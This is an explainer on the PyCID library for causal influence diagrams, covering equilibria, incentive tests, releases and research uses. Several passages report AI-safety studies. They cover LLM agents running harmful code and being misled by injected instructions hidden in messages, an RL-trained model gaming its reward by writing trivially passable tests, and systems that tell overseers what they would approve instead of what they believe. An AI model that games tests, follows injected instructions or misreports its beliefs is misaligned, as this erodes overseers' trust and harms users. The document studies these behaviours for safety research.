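`get_ne` searches for Nash equilibria in the whole game, `get_ne_in_sg` searches for them in the subgame containing the listed decisions, and `get_spe` returns subgame perfect equilibria. Each equilibrium is a list of decision rules, one per decision. The `"enumpure"` option restricts the search to pure policies. According to Fox and colleagues, this option replaces the three methods in the 2021 paper whose names begin with `get_all_pure`, which were removed in version 0.8.

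Without that restriction, the taxi game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Suppose taxi 2 always goes to the expensive hotel when taxi 1 is at the cheap one, and follows taxi 1 to the expensive hotel with probability s. Taxi 1 then expects 2s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 3s from the expensive hotel and 3 from the cheap one. If s is at least 2/3, taxi 2's threat to follow means taxi 1 is no better off at the expensive hotel, so each such value of s gives an equilibrium in which taxi 1 stays at the cheap one.

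In a game, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the other agents learn of it in time to adapt. Suppose a regulator forces taxi 2 to use the expensive hotel. If taxi 1 does not find out, it keeps to its equilibrium policy and both taxis earn 2. `expected_utility` returns these payoffs with `intervention={"D2": "e"}`. If taxi 1 knows in advance, it moves to the cheap hotel and the payoffs become 3 and 5. To compute this second result, the user has to build the rule into the model and solve it again.

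### Larger games and the Gambit solver

Hammond and colleagues' 2021 algorithm finds subgame perfect equilibria by working backwards from the smallest subgames. If a subgame has one unsolved decision, the algorithm picks the action with the highest expected utility in each situation. If several decisions depend on one another, it converts the subgame to a game tree and passes it to Gambit, an open-source package for solving games. It then turns the solved decisions into chance nodes and moves on to the next larger subgame.

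The conversion to a game tree orders the variables so that each comes after those with arrows into it, then branches in that order. It needs to branch only on decisions and the variables that agents observe, and it averages over the rest. Where an agent cannot tell two points in the tree apart, the conversion groups them so that the agent must follow the same rule at both.

PyCID originally used the Nashpy package to find equilibria with random policies, which limited it to two agents. The release notes collected by ecosyste.ms record the switch to pygambit, Gambit's Python interface, which removed that limit. A later release made the tree conversion in `get_spe` considerably faster.

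Splitting a game into subgames can save a lot of time. Hammond and colleagues (2023) compared how long it takes to solve a game as a MACID and as a game tree. In their game, every agent shows heads or tails. The first agent scores only if everyone shows heads. The others play matching pennies in pairs, where one partner wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each pair is a subgame in the MACID, but the tree has no smaller subgames. With nine agents, solving the MACID was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree. The researchers designed this game to split well, and they expect the two methods to take similar times when a game doesn't split.

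### When there is no equilibrium to find

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because whoever is losing would rather switch, so a search with `"enumpure"` finds nothing. It has an equilibrium in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents can use mixed policies. Under a mixed policy, an agent makes one random draw at the start to select a complete plan for all its decisions.

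PyCID returns a separate rule for each decision, so an agent can randomize at each one but cannot use the same coin toss for two of them. Game theorists call such a set of rules a behavioural policy, and a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

In one game, a player hides two coins, one after the other, and forgets how the first was placed before placing the second. The player scores 1 if the coins match and an opponent fails to guess which side they show, and 0 otherwise. The opponent wants the score to be 0. If the player always hides two heads, or always two tails, the opponent can guess correctly every time. If the player tosses separately for each coin, the coins match only half the time, so the average score against an opponent who guesses at random is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for always hiding two heads. No behavioural policy, which randomises separately at each decision,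 is stable. If the player instead uses a single toss to choose between two heads and two tails, the average score is 1/2 whatever the opponent guesses, and an equilibrium exists.

The player's problem is poor recall. An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it sees all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. A weaker condition, sufficient recall, requires only that the relevance graph restricted to the agent's own decisions has no cycle. If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has a Nash equilibrium and a subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies. An agent with a single decision always has sufficient recall, so both taxis have it. The coin-hider does not, because the best way to place each coin depends on the policy for placing the other.

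Without sufficient recall, a game may have no subgame perfect equilibrium, even in mixed policies. In Hammond and colleagues' counterexample, one agent links two choices, A and B, through a shared random draw. Another agent sees a clue about A but has a payoff that depends on B. The clue is therefore also evidence about B, but what it indicates about B reverses depending on a third agent's hidden choice. Subgame perfection requires a policy that is a best response to each of the third agent's possible choices, and no such policy exists.

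Subgame perfection can also fail to rule out implausible equilibria when a game has no smaller subgames. The 2021 paper gives the example of two governments deciding whether to launch a cyberattack on each other. Peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, but peace stops being one if each government allows for even a tiny chance that the other attacks by mistake. A trembling hand perfect equilibrium must withstand such mistakes. PyCID's three solving methods do not test for this.

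### Why a decision matters to an agent

An equilibrium specifies what agents do, but not why a choice matters to them. Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal identified four possible reasons in 2007, which they called reasoning patterns, and PyCID can detect them from the graph:

- **Direct effect:** the decision affects the agent's own utility without going through anyone else's decision, as when a taxi picks the hotel with better tips.
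- **Manipulation:** the decision changes what is best for another agent, who sees it and reacts. Taxi 1 does this when it takes the expensive hotel and so makes the cheap one better for taxi 2.
- **Signalling:** the agent's action conveys something it knows and another agent wants to know, as a degree may convey that a worker is hard-working.
- **Revealing or denying:** the agent controls whether another agent learns something, perhaps without knowing it itself. A seller who decides whether to allow an independent inspection is an example.

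These patterns do not replace the incentive tests, such as those for value of information and response incentives. In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed support for multi-agent incentives among PyCID's likely extensions. It does not appear in any later release notes, and the documentation for version 0.8.2 still describes incentive tests only for diagrams with a single decision. According to a September 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, the code was last changed in September 2023.

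A user can still test one decision at a time, just as when a single agent makes several decisions. In a 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues do this for an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it must infer from the human's actions. They take the earlier actions as given and test the robot's next decision. The graph admits a response incentive on the human's preferences, as a designer would hope, and an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the environment.

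This workaround misses the influence a policy has when other agents anticipate it. In the taxi game, it finds no instrumental control incentive for taxi 2 on taxi 1's choice, because no arrow runs from D2 to D1. Yet taxi 2 earns 5 instead of 3 if taxi 1 expects it to always take the expensive hotel. Its company could therefore gain by publicly committing to that policy before taxi 1 moves. To represent this, the 2023 paper adds a node for each agent's decision rule, with arrows showing which rules depend on which others.

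## Who has used PyCID, and what limits it

Most of the visible work with PyCID comes from the people who wrote it. Ecosyste.ms counted 611 changes to its code by March 2023, and four of the six researchers who presented the library in 2021 made 564 of them. Outside that group, one team has had language models build diagrams with PyCID, and several papers use the same theory, apparently without needing the software.

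### The developers' own research

Hammond and colleagues' 2023 paper on causality in games presents PyCID as the library for applying its methods. The developers have also written notebooks that work through the examples in their papers, but these don't always match the library's code. Ecosyste.ms' *causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests* lists a now-closed report that a fairness notebook failed because it called a method the `CID` class did not have.

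PyCID can also generate random diagrams, which help researchers look for counterexamples. For instance, running `admits_voi` and `quantitative_voi` on random models should soon find more cases like the earlier one, where the graph admits value of information (VoI) but the agent gains nothing by seeing the variable.

A random search for counterexamples would miss some false conjectures. If a conjecture fails only when two effects cancel exactly, randomly drawn probabilities will almost never produce the failure. Also, a report that `random_cids` sometimes runs forever was still open in mid-2024.

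### Diagrams drawn by a language model

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents draw a causal influence diagram (CID) before taking actions such as running code or operating a phone. Given the user's instruction and a list of possible actions, the model builds the diagram by calling functions such as `add_node` and `add_edge`. Another function checks the diagram for cycles and disconnected parts.

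The program then converts the diagram to text and puts it at the start of the agent's prompt. The prompt tells the agent to find the node that matches its current stage of the task and to work out how to act more safely and helpfully. After each action, the model can revise the diagram.

In this experiment, PyCID only stores the graph. The researchers wrote the functions that build and check it, and the nodes have written descriptions instead of probabilities. The agent reads the diagram but does not solve it or run PyCID's incentive tests, so the experiment is evidence about using diagrams as prompts, not about those tests.

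One of the benchmarks, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which a coding agent receives harmful code to run or a request to write some. The researchers compared their method with a basic prompt and with one that tells the agent to put safety first. The agents refused this share of the cases:

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | With a CID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% |
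| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

With a CID, the GPT-4o agent still carried out the harmful action in 41.8% of cases, compared with 54.2% under the safety prompt and 69.9% under the basic one.

The improvement was larger on a set of 35 risky phone tasks, where the GPT-4o agent refused 80% with a CID, 54 percentage points more than with a safety prompt. Most of this gain depended on revising the diagram during the task, since the agent refused only 37.1% when it kept the first diagram throughout. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a suggestion in a text message, but the messages discuss a theft. The first diagram could not include that risk because the agent had not yet read the messages.

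The extra caution made some agents less helpful. Success on low-risk phone tasks fell by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading messages. Agents also did worse on harmless tasks that resembled harmful ones, such as buying distilled water on the dark web. Hahm and colleagues consider refusal reasonable in such cases, although it counts as failure on the benchmark. Each action cost about three times as much as it did without a diagram.

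It is unclear how much the causal structure itself contributed. The prompt for the diagram asks for safety outcomes, with illegality and cybercrime as examples, and each revision makes the model reconsider the risks. An agent that updated an ordinary list of risks just as often might do equally well, but neither baseline tests this.

A model that an attacker can fool may also draw a misleading diagram. In ten phone tasks, the agent found hidden instructions in places such as a message or a social media post. The GPT-4o agent resisted seven of these attacks with a CID and one without. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from none to one, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed at three. Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to the diagram in response to the attacker's text.

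### A proof about short-sighted training

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) to support a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of its current and future rewards, so training can reinforce an early action for making later rewards easier to get in a way the designer did not intend. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

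A task with three steps is enough to show the proof. The first action, a₁, leads to a state s₁, which affects s₂, which affects s₃. Each state has its own reward. The later actions need no nodes of their own, because the arrows between states can include their effects. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, all three rewards are utility nodes, and a₁ has a path to each:

- a₁ → s₁ → r₁
- a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → r₂
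- a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

These paths pass through every state and reward, so the graph admits an ICI on all of them. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for a₁ are its immediate reward rI and the approval rA, which both depend on s₁. The action still affects s₂ and s₃, but no path leads from them to rI or rA, so the graph admits no ICI on the later states or their rewards. The same argument holds for any number of steps.

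The proof is short enough to do by hand, and PyCID can check it:

```python
chain = [("a1", "s1"), ("s1", "s2"), ("s2", "s3"),
         ("s2", "r2"), ("s3", "r3")]

rl = pycid.CID(chain + [("s1", "r1")],
               decisions=["a1"], utilities=["r1", "r2", "r3"])
mona = pycid.CID(chain + [("s1", "rI"), ("s1", "rA")],
                 decisions=["a1"], utilities=["rI", "rA"])

pycid.admits_ici_list(rl, "a1")    # every node
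pycid.admits_ici_list(mona, "a1")  # a1, s1, rI and rA
```

According to the theorem, an ordinary agent "has" these incentives, but the criterion shows only that the graph admits them. The negative claim about MONA, which is the one that matters for safety, holds for every model with that graph.

It also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. If approval waits for the actual result, the graph needs an arrow from s₃ to rA, and the incentive returns:

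```python
mona.add_edge("s3", "rA")
pycid.admits_ici(mona, "a1", "s3")  # True
```

Farquhar and colleagues found the same thing in experiments: agents could learn to exploit their rewards over several steps if approval depended on outcomes.

In another experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, so it scored well in training but poorly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote much better code.

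With this method, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving an action. It may also set up a later exploit by accident if the first step earns a high immediate reward.

### A proof about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses CIDs to study whether developers can train an AI system to report what it believes about things the developers cannot observe. Tom Everitt, who made about a third of the changes to PyCID's code, co-wrote the paper.

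Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather. The system and its developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but neither observes whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can use them to make a good guess about whether it was sunny. However, the CID has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node, because the developers cannot check answers against a fact they do not observe.

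One system might give its own best guess, while another predicts which answer the developers would mark as correct. If the developers' feedback is always right in training, both can earn the same reward, but they may give different answers in a new situation where the developers would be mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

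PyCID could draw the weather diagram, but it could not carry out the proof, because it evaluates one specified model at a time and the theorem concerns how an agent would adapt to every possible change in its environment.

### Releases and dependencies

PyCID first appeared on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, in March 2021. Version 0.8.0 followed on 29 September 2022. Version 0.8.2, released on 19 September 2023, changed only type annotations, to fix failing code checks. The package page by Fox and colleagues still listed it as the latest version in December 2026. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 41 downloads from PyPI in a month and no other package that required PyCID.

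The libraries PyCID depends on have kept changing. In July 2021 the developers restricted PyCID to version 0.1.13 of pgmpy because later versions caused bugs, according to the release notes on ecosyste.ms. PyCID's model classes extend pgmpy's `BayesianNetwork` class, which pgmpy 1.0 replaced with `DiscreteBayesianNetwork`. PyCID 0.8.2 therefore needs a pgmpy version earlier than 1.0, and anyone who also uses a newer version can keep PyCID in a separate Python environment.

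Game solving also depends on Gambit, which is now at version 16.7.0. If `get_ne` fails with a recent version, an older one may work. Gambit's *Install* page explains how to install a specific version with pip.

Two problems that users reported after the last release were still open in mid-2024. One user could not install PyCID through pip. Another reported that it failed to calculate a Nash equilibrium for a game with perfect recall. Such a game always has an equilibrium if agents can randomize, so the fault was probably in the software or in how the user entered the game, unless the user had searched only for pure policies.

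### What the developers planned and delivered

In early 2021, the developers planned to add numerical value of information (VoI) and value of control, random games, and equilibria in which agents randomize. They have since added all of these. Incentive tests for games are still missing, and a request for a multi-agent VoI test was open in mid-2024.

PyCID also has no function for measuring the size of a response incentive (RI) or an ICI. Measuring either one requires counterfactuals, which the user has to build by hand. The user first gives every source of randomness its own chance node, so that the parents of every other variable fully determine its value. The user then duplicates those other variables and connects both sets to the same sources of randomness. One set represents what happened, and the other represents what would have happened under a different action.

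For someone who only wants to solve a decision problem with one objective, pyAgrum is an alternative with more recent documentation. PyAgrum's *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS* describes how to build, save and solve influence diagrams, including LIMIDs, in which an agent may forget what it saw earlier. The user would still have to write the incentive tests. The ICI test is simple enough to run without PyCID, using the graph library NetworkX:

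```python
import networkx as nx

def ici_nodes(edges, decision, utilities):
    g = nx.DiGraph(edges)
    return [x for x in g
            if nx.has_path(g, decision, x)
            and any(nx.has_path(g, x, u) for u in utilities)]
```

The tests for VoI, RI and value of control take more work because they also need d-separation.

### Finite lists of values

PyCID's tables need finite domains, so a user would have to divide a continuous variable, such as the temperature in the weather example, into bands. With four possible questions and 20 bands for each of the three measurements, the table for the system's answer has 20³ × 4 = 32,000 columns. With 40 bands, it has 256,000. pgmpy now supports models that mix discrete and continuous variables, but PyCID does not use them.

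The list of actions is also the same whatever the agent observes, which is awkward in economics. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) gives the example of a consumer who decides how much to spend in each of two periods and cannot spend more than they have. In PyCID, the user would have to list fixed amounts and attach a large penalty to any the consumer could not afford.

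Sebastian Benthall contributed to PyCID's drawing function and requested a multi-agent VoI test. He and Lujan are now building a separate library, scikit-agent, whose models can place limits on decisions and include variables with no assigned probabilities.

### An agent that finds the best policy

PyCID's incentive definitions concern optimal policies, but training may not find one, especially if the benefit is small. If the utility in the earlier example, where an agent sees S and chooses D, equals S × D with probability 0.5005 and −S × D otherwise, the only optimal policy is still D = S, so the model has an RI on S. But that policy's average utility is only 0.001 per decision, while the utility of each decision is 1 or −1. A system learning by trial and error would need on the order of a million attempts to tell the better action from the worse one. Users could see how small the benefit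 is with `quantitative_voi`, but not with `admits_ri`.

### A diagram that may be wrong

The most common objection to this kind of analysis is that someone has to draw the graph and may get it wrong. Everitt and colleagues reply that nobody can infer incentives without making causal assumptions, and that a diagram at least lets others check them.

A simple case supports the reply. Suppose a platform shows users randomly chosen posts, P, and records their later opinions, I, and clicks, C. Its recommender earns reward for clicks. Perhaps opinions affect what users click, or perhaps users change their opinions after reading what they clicked on. The same data fit both accounts, because the joint probabilities factor either way:

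Pr(I, C | P) = Pr(I | P) × Pr(C | I, P) = Pr(C | P) × Pr(I | C, P)

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinions if opinions affect clicks, but not if the effect runs only from clicks to opinions. More data of the same kind would not show which is true, even though the platform chose the posts at random. To find out, the platform would have to change opinions by some means other than the posts, or know whether the opinions or the clicks came first.

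The reply does not make a doubtful diagram more reliable, but a user can choose which kind of error to risk. Adding an arrow can create new paths and never removes one, so it can turn a negative ICI result into a positive one but not the reverse. Including a doubtful arrow is therefore the safer choice when trying to rule out an ICI. This rule is not safe for information links in the VoI and RI tests, because letting the agent see one more variable can make another observation useless to it.
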